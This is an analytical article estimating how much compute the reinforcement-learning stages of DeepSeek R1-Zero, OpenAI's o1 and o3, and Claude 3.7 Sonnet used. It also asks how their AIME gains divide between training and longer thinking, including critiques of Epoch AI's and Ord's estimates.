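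Even a well-tuned service with plenty of users, generating 14,800 tokens per second per node, uses only 14% of a node's peak speed. This counts 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Each user receives 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a node must be generating about 700 answers at once. R1-Zero's training had far fewer answers to batch together, with 8,192 rollouts over 64 nodes, or 128 per node, and that number fell as the shorter ones finished.

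The longest rollouts also held up the rest. The run had 650 rounds in 198 hours, so a round took 18 minutes on average, including the 16 updates. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI gives for R1's public service, a rollout of 32,768 tokens would take 11 minutes and one of 65,536 would take 22. A few very long solutions could therefore take up most of a round, leaving many processors with little to do. DeepSeek-AI reduced the delay by adding a small module that predicted several tokens ahead, so that the main model could check them together.

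The service speeds give a rough idea of how many hours the work itself needed:

| Task, for 43 billion tokens | Speed assumed | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rollouts | Public service, writing | 6,400 |
| Scoring them with the reference copy | Public service, reading | 2,900 |
| Updating the model | V3's pretraining | 7,700 |
| Total | | 17,000 |

The total is about a sixth of the hours that DeepSeek-AI reports. Small batches, waiting for the longest rollouts, and moving models in and out of the processors' memory probably account for most of the rest. Longer rollouts cannot explain the gap, because they would have to average about 48,000 tokens, and the limit was 32,768 for most of the run.

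Developers can avoid some of this waste. Khatri and colleagues compared two training setups for an 8-billion-parameter model, both with some processors generating rollouts while others train. In the usual setup, the model generates a complete batch before the updates that use it. In PipelineRL, the generating processors run continuously and receive updated parameters even in the middle of a solution. Both methods reached similar final scores, but PipelineRL used much less GPU time because the processors were idle less often. A later run could repeat R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts in far fewer GPU-hours, with almost no change in FLOP.

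### Epoch AI's early estimate

Ege Erdil made the 20% estimate for Epoch AI shortly after R1's release, when the number of rollouts per step was unknown. He used 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each, figures taken from DeepSeek-AI's earlier work. The other inputs were 8,000 steps, 4,000 tokens per answer and 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, including an allowance for attention. The result was 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

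| | Epoch AI's estimate | Count from the published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Rollouts per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 8,000 (assumed) |
| FLOP per active parameter per token | 8 | 10 |
| Total FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Share of V3's pretraining | about 20% | about 0.5% |

Almost all of the error comes from the estimate of rollouts per step, which was 128 times too high. The other three inputs were low, which reduced the overall error to a factor of about 39. Erdil had named the number of rollouts per step as the largest source of uncertainty, but his example was a twofold error.

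The GPU-hours that DeepSeek-AI later published rule out the estimate, whatever the length of the rollouts. Even at full utilization, R1-Zero's processors could have delivered only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, well short of the estimated 6.1 × 10²³. In 8-bit arithmetic the maximum doubles to 7.2 × 10²³, but the estimate would still require 84% utilization, about five times that of V3's pretraining. At the same utilization as pretraining, reinforcement learning would have used about 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3.8% of V3's total, which is a sensible upper limit for the true share.

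Epoch AI's dollar estimate for turning V3 into R1 was closer, at about $1 million, or roughly three and a half times DeepSeek-AI's figure of $294,000. Epoch AI assumed far too much arithmetic, but it also assumed that the processors would work as efficiently as in pretraining, and the two errors partly cancelled out. Erdil thought it unrealistic that utilization would be five times worse than in pretraining, but the published settings suggest that it was about eight times worse.

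A later Epoch AI article on how much further reasoning training could scale repeated the figures of 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 20% and suggested them as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1. The original article has no correction. Any estimate for o1 that uses this baseline starts about 39 times too high and would also have to allow for the unknown differences between R1 and o1.

Epoch AI's assumptions about utilization have since moved closer to the published evidence. Denain and Wu, also writing for Epoch AI, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, and only the appendix range includes R1-Zero's 4.4%.

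### What the figures leave out

The hours DeepSeek-AI reports cover only the final runs and the generation of R1's fine-tuning data. Before training R1-Zero, the company tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using Nvidia's older A100 processors, but it does not say how many hours this took. Its cost table for R1 also has no entry for failed runs, testing, the small models it later trained on R1's solutions, or the people who rewrote and checked the worked examples.

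The V3 report states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments comparing designs, algorithms and data. V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training can hardly include training the internal R1 that helped write its training examples, since R1-Zero alone took 20 times as many. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists salaries and the cost of acquiring and labelling data as further omissions.

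These costs may be much larger than those of the final runs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, believes that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. It notes that a team spent several months developing one component of V3, its compressed form of attention. The hardware also serves users and other projects, so only part of that sum is a cost of V3 and R1.

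Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Training V3-Base and R1 cost about $5.9 million in total at the GPU rental price DeepSeek-AI assumed. If final runs made up a similar share of DeepSeek-AI's spending, its total compute spending for the two models would be between $26 million and $61 million.

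The ratio of 4% to 5% compares one successful run with another, and including the missing development costs could raise or lower it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was newer than pretraining, so DeepSeek-AI may have needed more trial runs for each hour of final training. But it had also refined its pretraining methods over several generations of models.

### The $294,000 headline

When the *Nature* paper appeared in September 2025, some news outlets presented $294,000 as the whole cost of R1. CTV News reported it as the cost of training the model and compared it with American companies' figures. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek Model* did the same and suggested that DeepSeek had spent so little because it used reinforcement learning.

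The $294,000 covered only the stages added to V3-Base, which had cost about $5.6 million, 19 times as much. Scientific American correctly reported the figure as an addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that it excludes V3. A company starting from nothing would have had to pay for both, about $5.9 million in processor time, even if it had known exactly what to do. Another developer can now pay only for the reasoning stage, because DeepSeek-AI has published V3-Base's weights.

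## From GPT-4o to o1 and o3

OpenAI achieved the first large AIME gain of this kind, four months before DeepSeek-AI released R1. It announced o1 on 12 September 2024, releasing an early version, o1-preview, the same day and the full model in December. OpenAI published the scores but did not disclose which base model it used, the number of rollouts or the amount of compute, so outsiders have had to infer those details.

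The idea behind o1 was several years old. In an October 2024 talk that OpenAI published, Giambattista Parascandolo, an o1 researcher, recalled testing GPT-3 in 2021 on a simple word problem. A shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighs 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave the total weight as 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When the prompt told it to think first, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and correctly answered 322.

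Such prompts helped, but the model could not reason reliably for long. It also had few examples to learn from, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. To address this, OpenAI let the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

### The scores on AIME 2024

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time:

| Scoring method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
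|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Best of 1,000, picked by a scoring model | – | – | 93% |

At pass@1, o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o, equivalent to almost 20 more correct answers on the 30 questions. R1 scored only 41 points higher than V3, but DeepSeek-AI had already trained V3 on examples made with an early R1. GPT-4o came out before any public reasoning model, so it is probably closer than V3 to a conventional chat model.

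The text of OpenAI's announcement reports 12% for GPT-4o, or 1.8 questions out of 15, which matches neither figure in the table. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but it is less than one question in 30 and hardly affects the size of the gain. In the October talk, the researchers quoted about 13% for GPT-4o, 57% for o1-preview and 83% for o1, without saying that these were majority-vote scores.

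To get the 93% result, o1 wrote 1,000 solutions to each question, and a separate trained model scored them to choose which one to submit. Unlike pass@k, this method does not need the answer key. But OpenAI does not report a GPT-4o score with this method, so the 93% cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's results.

Extra attempts alone could not have produced the gain. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts at each question raised GPT-4o's score by only 4 points, leaving it 61 points below o1's score with a single attempt. On most AIME questions, GPT-4o's most common answer was wrong.

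The effect of longer reasoning is harder to separate from the effect of training. OpenAI tested o1 at its highest test-time compute setting, and its announcement does not give the number of thinking tokens. The 65-point gain therefore combines what o1 learned in training with the benefit of a longer chain of thought.

The gain was much smaller on some other tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, o1 scored 90.8% and GPT-4o scored 88.0%. OpenAI also found that people did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's on some writing tasks.

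### Two curves without units

OpenAI published two plots with the announcement, showing o1's pass@1 score on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis. The score rises fairly steadily with training compute in one plot and with the compute used for answering in the other.

A straight line on such a plot has the form

$$\text{score} \approx a + b\log_{10} C$$

where C is the compute and b is the number of points gained each time compute grows tenfold. Equal gains therefore need ever larger additions of compute. If the first tenfold increase takes 9 extra units, the next takes 90 and the one after that 900.

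Neither horizontal axis has units. If the true compute were 1,000 times larger at every point, the line would have the same slope and only the constant a would change. The training plot would look the same for a run costing $100,000 as for one costing $100 million. The plot shows that more reinforcement learning raised the score, but not how much compute OpenAI used for it.

Relative distances along the axes can still be informative. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold is typically needed to match the gain from increasing test-time compute 100-fold.

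OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts confirmed in a May 2025 talk that the training in the first plot was reinforcement learning, according to a Chinese transcript (Roger's Note, *九年內實現AGI?*, 2025).

### Whether o1 shares GPT-4o's base model

OpenAI's staff have come close to naming o1's base model. In the same talk, Roberts showed a slide on which all of GPT-4o's compute was pretraining. He said OpenAI had added some reinforcement learning for o1 and perhaps a little more for o3. This most naturally suggests that all three models used the same pretraining, but Roberts called the slide schematic. The slide is good evidence that pretraining did not grow much, but only moderate evidence that o1 used GPT-4o's base model.

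Thompson (2025), in *o4*, quotes Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, as saying in January 2025 that o1 draws on a pretrained "GPT-4 scale model". If he was right, o1's gain did not come from a much larger base model. But several OpenAI models could fit that description, so the remark is weak evidence that the base was GPT-4o in particular.

In o1's system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI states that "the base model remained the same". OpenAI is comparing a nearly finished version of o1 with later releases of o1, so the statement is not evidence about whether o1 shares a base model with GPT-4o.

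OpenAI publishes each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, which gives another clue to the base model. The forum discussion *What is o3's base model?* notes that GPT-4o and o1 both have a cutoff in late 2023. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* treats a different cutoff as strong evidence of a different base, on the grounds that post-training probably can't move the date. A matching cutoff is weaker evidence of a shared base, since a company can pretrain more than one model on text ending at about the same time. The match makes it unlikely that o1 has a newer base, but it doesn't establish that the base is GPT-4o's.

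The MAA held the 2024 exams early that year, so a base model with a late-2023 cutoff could not have memorised them in pretraining. OpenAI could still have included them in post-training, and it has not published o1's training problems.

The AI Futures Project also uses the price per token, assuming that models of similar size cost a similar amount to run. This is the weakest of the clues. The group estimates that GPT-4.5 is about 5 times as large as GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 costs about 15 times as much per output token. The group attributes the gap partly to the difficulty of running larger models and partly to a possible markup to discourage use.

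Patel and Kourabi (2025) state as fact in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a SemiAnalysis article, that OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. Their later article, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), extends the claim to o3 and the GPT-5 series. SemiAnalysis may have industry sources, but neither article cites one for this claim. Because the same two people wrote both articles, the second does not independently confirm the first. Epoch AI more cautiously calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1.

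The evidence makes it likely that o1 shares GPT-4o's base, and nothing public contradicts this. But the evidence is much weaker than DeepSeek-AI's explicit statement that it built R1 on V3-Base.

The comparison between the smaller o1-mini and GPT-4o mini, the small chat model, is no cleaner. Hongyu Ren, another speaker in OpenAI's October 2024 talk, said the company had given more weight to reasoning data in o1-mini's pretraining. Its lead over GPT-4o mini may therefore come partly from pretraining.

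### Two models called o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, but the model it released under that name on 16 April 2025 was a different one. The AI Futures Project quotes ARC Prize, which tested both, as saying that OpenAI had confirmed the difference. The group estimates that the December model, which made 1,024 attempts at each of ARC Prize's puzzles, used about 100 times as much compute on them as the released model.

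The December o3 scored 96.7% on AIME 2024, or 29 of the 30 questions. Thompson compares this with 83.3% for o1, which is o1's majority-vote score. If OpenAI scored o3 the same way, the gain was four questions. Comparing 96.7% with o1's pass@1 score of 74.4% would make the gain look like almost seven.

OpenAI (2025) reported that the April model scored 98.4% at pass@1 on AIME 2025 with access to Python. Many AIME questions become much easier when a model can run a program to search through the possibilities, and OpenAI warns against comparing this figure with scores obtained without tools.

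The base model is less certain for o3 than for o1. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that OpenAI built the December o3 on GPT-4o and the released version on GPT-4.1, a newer and cheaper model. It thought GPT-4.5 was a less likely base for the December version because of the compute needed. Epoch AI considers GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 plausible for o3 and calls its pairing of o3 with GPT-4o speculative.

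The best clue to the December model's base is a February 2025 paper in which OpenAI tested o3 on programming contests from late 2023 and 2024. OpenAI stated that all of these contests took place after o3's training data ended, which is compatible with GPT-4o's base and makes a newer one unlikely.

The forum discussion relies instead on o3-mini, which has the same late-2023 knowledge cutoff as GPT-4o and o1. One participant objects that a mini model may have its own base model. Ren's account of o1-mini supports this objection, so o3-mini's cutoff is weak evidence about o3.

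The choice between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may matter less than it seems. In a 2025 interview, Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI said the company made the standard-sized GPT-4.1 by applying new mid-training and post-training to an older pretrained model, which she did not name. (Mid-training is further training on selected text after the main pretraining run.)

An experiment on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data, provides fairly strong evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share a starting point. Researchers gave a model a preference for an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another model on the lists. The preference passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in both directions, but it generally did not pass between models with different bases.

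If they do, o3 probably uses GPT-4o's original pretraining whichever of the two OpenAI used. But GPT-4.1's mid-training could have added mathematical text that o1's base was not trained on. Comparing o1 with a GPT-4.1-based o3 would then not hold the base model fixed.

One argument for a new base model was that o3 seemed too capable to be o1 with more reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's training curve weakens that argument. A participant in the forum discussion read scores from the curve of about 45% at 2,000 steps, 55% at 4,000 and 67% at 8,000. Each doubling added 10 to 12 points, with no sign of levelling off. More reinforcement learning could likewise have kept raising o1's score without a new base model.

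### Ten times the compute, but of what

In its livestream for the o3 release, OpenAI showed a chart that plotted AIME score against training compute, with o1 and o3 on the same curve. On the chart, the final o3 has ten times the training compute of the final o1. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, attributes the tenfold figure to OpenAI's staff, but according to Epoch AI, the presenters did not explain the chart any further. OpenAI's written announcement also mentions an additional order of magnitude of training compute, in a passage about scaling up reinforcement learning.

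Epoch AI argues that the chart's compute axis almost certainly leaves out pretraining. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis showed total compute, that version would have had only a ten-thousandth of o3's pretraining and reinforcement learning compute combined, yet still have beaten GPT-4o, which scored 9.3% with its pretraining complete. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with pretraining barely begun, which makes little sense.

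The spread of the points supports the same conclusion. Suppose all the versions share a base that took P units of compute to pretrain, and o3's reinforcement learning took R. The ratio between o3's total compute and that of the earliest o1 is then

$$\frac{P + R}{P + R/10{,}000}$$

Even if o3's reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pretraining, the ratio would be only about 2. The points could not span a factor of 10,000 unless pretraining took almost no compute. So "ten times the compute" means ten times the reinforcement learning compute, perhaps with other reasoning training included, and total compute increased by much less.

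The chart also shows roughly how quickly the score rose. The earliest version of o1 had about a thousandth of the final version's reinforcement learning and scored about 25%. If the final version is the one that scored 74.4%, o1 gained about 49 points over three tenfold increases in training, or about 16 points for each. The first thousandth of the training, with any worked examples that preceded it, had already raised the score from about 9% to 25%. Another tenfold increase at the same rate would take o1 to about 91%, so the curve has to flatten soon after.

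Comparing o1 with o3 does not isolate the effect of training compute. OpenAI reports that it also increased test-time reasoning by an order of magnitude, and it may have used a different base model.

### What o1's reinforcement learning may have cost

No one has published the cost of o1's reinforcement learning. The most-quoted hint comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic. He wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains". Companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

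It is unclear whether the two small figures refer to real models. Epoch AI suggests they may be hypothetical, while the AI Futures Project reads the passage as implying runs that cost between $1 million and $100 million. Amodei knew Anthropic's costs but could only estimate OpenAI's, and he acknowledged that outsiders could not determine everything even about DeepSeek's models. He was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, partly on the grounds that R1 was a cheap and unsurprising follow-up to o1.

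Amodei also wrote that R1 and o1 appeared to be at a similar scale, with similar results, which gives another way to estimate OpenAI's cost. DeepSeek-AI's added stages cost $294,000 at the rental price it assumed, which falls between Amodei's two figures. However, Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably the larger model, because it costs much more to run. If so, the same number of rollouts would have cost OpenAI more.

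Amodei's remark also gives a loose upper limit on the cost of o1's reinforcement learning. He made it a month after OpenAI announced o3, and it implies that no company had yet spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this stage of training. If o3's reinforcement learning cost less than $100 million and o1's used a tenth as much compute, then o1's would have cost less than about $10 million. This assumes that the tenfold increase in compute applies to the o3 announced in December as well as the released version.

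To compare these sums with pretraining, an estimate for GPT-4o is needed. OpenAI has not published one, but Amodei gives "a few $10M's" as the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from the same period. The last column assumes $30 million for GPT-4o:

| Assumption | o1's reinforcement learning | o3's, at ten times as much | o1's share of a $30 million pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
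| Same cost as R1's added stages | $0.3 million | $3 million | 1% |
| Amodei's higher figure | $1 million | $10 million | 3% |
| o3 at $100 million | $10 million | $100 million | 33% |

The range is more than thirtyfold, so the evidence suggests that o1's added training stage was small but doesn't establish how small. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training compute for early reasoning models, including o1, was most likely under 20%, but shows no calculation. The stage's share of arithmetic operations could also be well below its share of cost, as it was for R1-Zero.

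Later models that needed little compute for reasoning training are a poor guide to how much o1 needed. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. But Microsoft had first trained it on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI had no public reasoning model to learn from when it developed o1.

All of these figures are for a final training run. Parascandolo had joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning, three years before o1. When asked in the October 2024 talk, the researchers said that probably hundreds of approaches had not worked.

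## Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models whose thinking can be switched off

R1 and o1 had extra training that changed their weights, and they write much longer answers than the chat models they are compared with. A hybrid model helps separate the effects of these two differences, because its user can switch thinking on or off while the weights stay the same. The difference between its scores with and without thinking therefore comes only from what it writes before it answers.

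Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and called it the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that switching thinking on lets "the very same model" take longer. Developers can also set a thinking budget, which caps the number of thinking tokens. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says the model learned to think at length through reinforcement learning and answers more concisely with thinking off.

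### Scores with thinking on and off

Switching thinking on roughly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on AIME 2024. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a safety report covering many models, gives 30.0% with thinking off and 60.0% with it on. Those scores equal 9 and 18 of the 30 questions, which suggests a single attempt at each, so either score could be off by several points. R&D World lists 61.3% for the model, close to the higher score, and also 80.0%, which Anthropic got by sampling many solutions and using a scoring model to choose among them.

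Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, a hybrid model with public weights, gained even more. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives its scores in both modes for two years of the exam:

| Model | Exam | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | AIME 2024 | 40.1% | 85.7% | 45.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | AIME 2025 | 24.7% | 81.5% | 56.8 points |

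Qwen3 scored 15 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam with thinking off, but only 4 points lower with it on. The 2025 exam may have been harder to solve with short working, or Qwen3 may have seen some of the 2024 questions in training, which would help most when it has little room to work out the answer. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

Thinking helped Claude much less on tests that depend more on knowledge. According to the same safety report, thinking added 8 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and less than 2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

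Varying the thinking budget measures the effect of thinking more finely than switching it on or off. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens, much as o1's did. The model usually stopped before using its whole budget.

Changing the thinking budget on the same questions shows the effect of longer thinking more reliably than comparing a model's long answers with its short ones, because models write more when a question is hard. On 366 contest problems from 2024, R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its longest answers therefore went to the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

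Token counts are also a poor guide to accuracy across models. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on eight kinds of task. On AIME 2025, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens. On GPQA Diamond, Claude used more tokens than R1.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the "before" model

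Comparing the model with thinking on and off misses any effect of training on the answers it gives without thinking, since both modes use the trained weights. Measuring that effect requires an earlier model. Epoch AI compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it ran with thinking off and with three thinking budgets.

Epoch AI measured each step as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in pretraining compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was equivalent to using roughly 10 times as much pretraining compute. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, and because these gains multiply, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2. The percentage-point gains may not be split evenly.

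On AIME 2024, the gain in points is split less evenly. DeepSeek-AI measured 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 14 points higher with thinking off, and switching thinking on added another 30 points, about two thirds of the total gain. These proportions are rough because two different groups ran the tests, which had only 30 questions.

The total gain is much more certain. Balachandran and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking five times each on 933 AIME questions from 1983 to 2024. The models scored 18.4% and 72.8% respectively, a gap of 54 points. On AIME 2025, which came out after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, they scored 4.0% and 58.7%, a gap of 55 points. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain 3.7's lead.

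Epoch AI's split has two weaknesses. First, even with thinking off, 3.7 wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as 3.5, so the comparison did not hold answer length fixed. Thinking multiplied the count by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times. Second, a larger thinking budget tends to produce a larger gain, so the share of the gain credited to thinking depends on the budget.

The other weakness is that 3.7 may not be 3.5 with reasoning training added. Epoch AI considers it plausible that it is, because Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) describes the standard mode as "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". That description would fit either further training on the same base model or a new base. Anthropic also says it optimised its reasoning models somewhat less for contest problems and more for the work businesses use them for. Some of what Epoch AI attributes to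 reasoning training may therefore come from other post-training or better pretraining. The comparison between 3.7's two modes is unaffected, because it does not involve 3.5.

### Ord's case that most of the gain is longer answers

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), used the same pair of models and Epoch AI's data, but adjusted for the length of the answers. His method has three steps:

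1. Plot Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at each setting against the number of output tokens, on a logarithmic axis, and draw a straight line through the points.
2. Read off the line's height at the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. This estimates what 3.7 would score with answers as short as 3.5's.
3. Credit the gap between that estimate and 3.5's actual score to reinforcement learning. Credit the rest of the gain, along the line, to longer answers.

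He applied it to three tests, including OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam in the AIME's style.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The share depends on how far along the line the comparison goes. If G is the gain at equal length, b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and k is the ratio of the two token counts, then

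$$\text{share from longer answers} = \frac{b\log_{10}k}{G + b\log_{10}k}$$

On MATH level 5, Ord's 28 points came from answers up to 30 times as long, which makes b about 19. With answers 10 times as long, the share would be 76%, and with answers 3 times as long it would be 60%. The 82% share therefore applies to one thinking budget, and a larger budget would raise it.

Much of the apparent disagreement with Epoch AI comes from the 2-to-3-fold lengthening between 3.5 and 3.7 with thinking off. Epoch AI counts the effect of that lengthening as training, while Ord counts it as longer answers. On Ord's line for MATH, it is worth 6 to 9 points. Adding those to his 6 points for training gives 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or roughly 35% to 44%, which is not far from Epoch AI's half. (The two still use different scales, so they need not match exactly.)

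The straight line is the weakest part of the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer answers than 3.5 did at every setting, so Ord had to extend the line beyond the data to reach 3.5's answer length. Scores also can't fall below zero, so the trend must flatten somewhere, and on the practice AIME the line comes close to zero. Ord acknowledges this and reports that flattening curves still give the larger share to longer answers.

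Ord also accepts that 3.5 might not be the right "before" model. He argues that if 3.7 had a better base, some of the small gain at equal length would come from that base, leaving even less for reinforcement learning. But he had only one pair of models, and he suggests extending the analysis to models from other companies.

### Extra attempts without reasoning training

Models without reasoning training improve only modestly when given the same extra compute, which suggests that longer answers are not enough by themselves. A majority vote over 64 answers added only 4 points to GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-AI ran the same test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score rose from 16.0% to 26.7%, or about three more questions.

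R1 solved 61.8% of the 366 contest problems with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 output tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o answers use about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 uses for one, but DeepSeek-AI found that a vote among 16 answers hardly raised GPT-4o's score.

DeepSeek-AI's explanation is that the samples in a vote are independent. A later attempt cannot use what an earlier one found or correct its mistakes, so the model may repeat the same error many times. A reasoning model can check a result, find that it fails and try another approach within a single answer.

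GPT-4o sometimes finds the right answer, but a majority vote discards it if a wrong answer is more common. Pass@k instead counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Balachandran and colleagues used it on AIME 2025, where going from one attempt to five raised GPT-4o from 7.3% to 13.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 4.0% to 10.0%. GPT-4o's score kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, up to 256. Even with five attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking did on a single attempt.

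The results on GPQA Diamond look more favourable to repeated sampling. GPT-4o rose from 48.1% to 74.2% with five attempts, close to the 77.7% that the best reasoning model scored with one. Balachandran and colleagues conclude that training a conventional model to pick its best answer, a simpler method, could have produced the recent gains on this test. But lucky guesses matter far more on GPQA than on the AIME. Each GPQA question has four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. GPT-4o's 74.2% is therefore weak evidence that it can reach the answers by reasoning.

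Voting is an imperfect substitute for a long chain of thought because each answer stays short. Balachandran and colleagues also had the model revise its answer repeatedly, which is closer to a long chain of thought. After each wrong answer, a second copy of the model, which knew the correct answer, gave feedback without revealing it. GPT-4o gained less from these revisions on AIME 2025 than from independent attempts, while o1 gained more. GPT-4o struggled to find flaws in its own mathematics, a skill that reasoning training improves.

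### Why the two contributions do not add up

Training and answer length affect each other. A model without reasoning training gains little from extra compute, and a trained model loses much of its advantage when it has to answer briefly. AIME 2024 scores for the two Claude models show this:

| | Little compute per question | Much more compute per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% (one answer) | 26.7% (majority vote of 64) |
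| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0% (thinking off) | 60.0% (thinking on) |

Voting and thinking use roughly comparable amounts of extra compute. A vote over 64 answers uses 64 times as many tokens as a single answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking uses about 20 to 60 times as many.

From the top left to the bottom right, the score rises by 44 points. Moving to 3.7 without extra compute adds 14 points, and giving 3.5 extra compute adds 10.7. Those two gains add up to only 24.7. The remaining 19.3 points appear only when the model has both:

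$$44 = \underbrace{14}_{\text{newer model alone}} + \underbrace{10.7}_{\text{compute alone}} + \underbrace{19.3}_{\text{both together}}$$

The share credited to each therefore depends on which is counted first. Counting the newer model first credits it with 14 points and compute with the other 30, or 68% of the gain. Counting compute first credits it with 10.7 points and the newer model with the other 33.3, or 76%. Ord uses the first order, since he measures training's effect on short answers and credits the rest of the gain to length. Someone who started by spending more compute per question on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would conclude from the same four scores that training mattered more.

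Part of such an interaction can come from the scale, because improvements show up less in scores near zero. Converting the scores to odds reduces this problem. Extra compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 3.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trained model still benefits more.

The four scores are too uncertain to estimate the size of the interaction precisely. If each score came from a different set of questions, the 19.3-point estimate would have a standard error of about 16. The actual error is probably smaller because all four scores come from the same questions, but the table mixes two evaluators and two ways of using extra compute. The comparison also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that 3.7 is 3.5 with reasoning training. GPT-4o provides stronger evidence that training makes extra tokens useful, since it gained almost nothing from voting on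 the 366 contest problems and made poor use of repeated revisions.

Ord acknowledges the interaction, writing that reinforcement learning teaches the model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. His main concern is that a company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but pays for thinking tokens every time someone asks a question.

### Whether the cost of thinking lasts

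Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counted thinking tokens as output. Generating 30 times as many tokens therefore cost 30 times as much.

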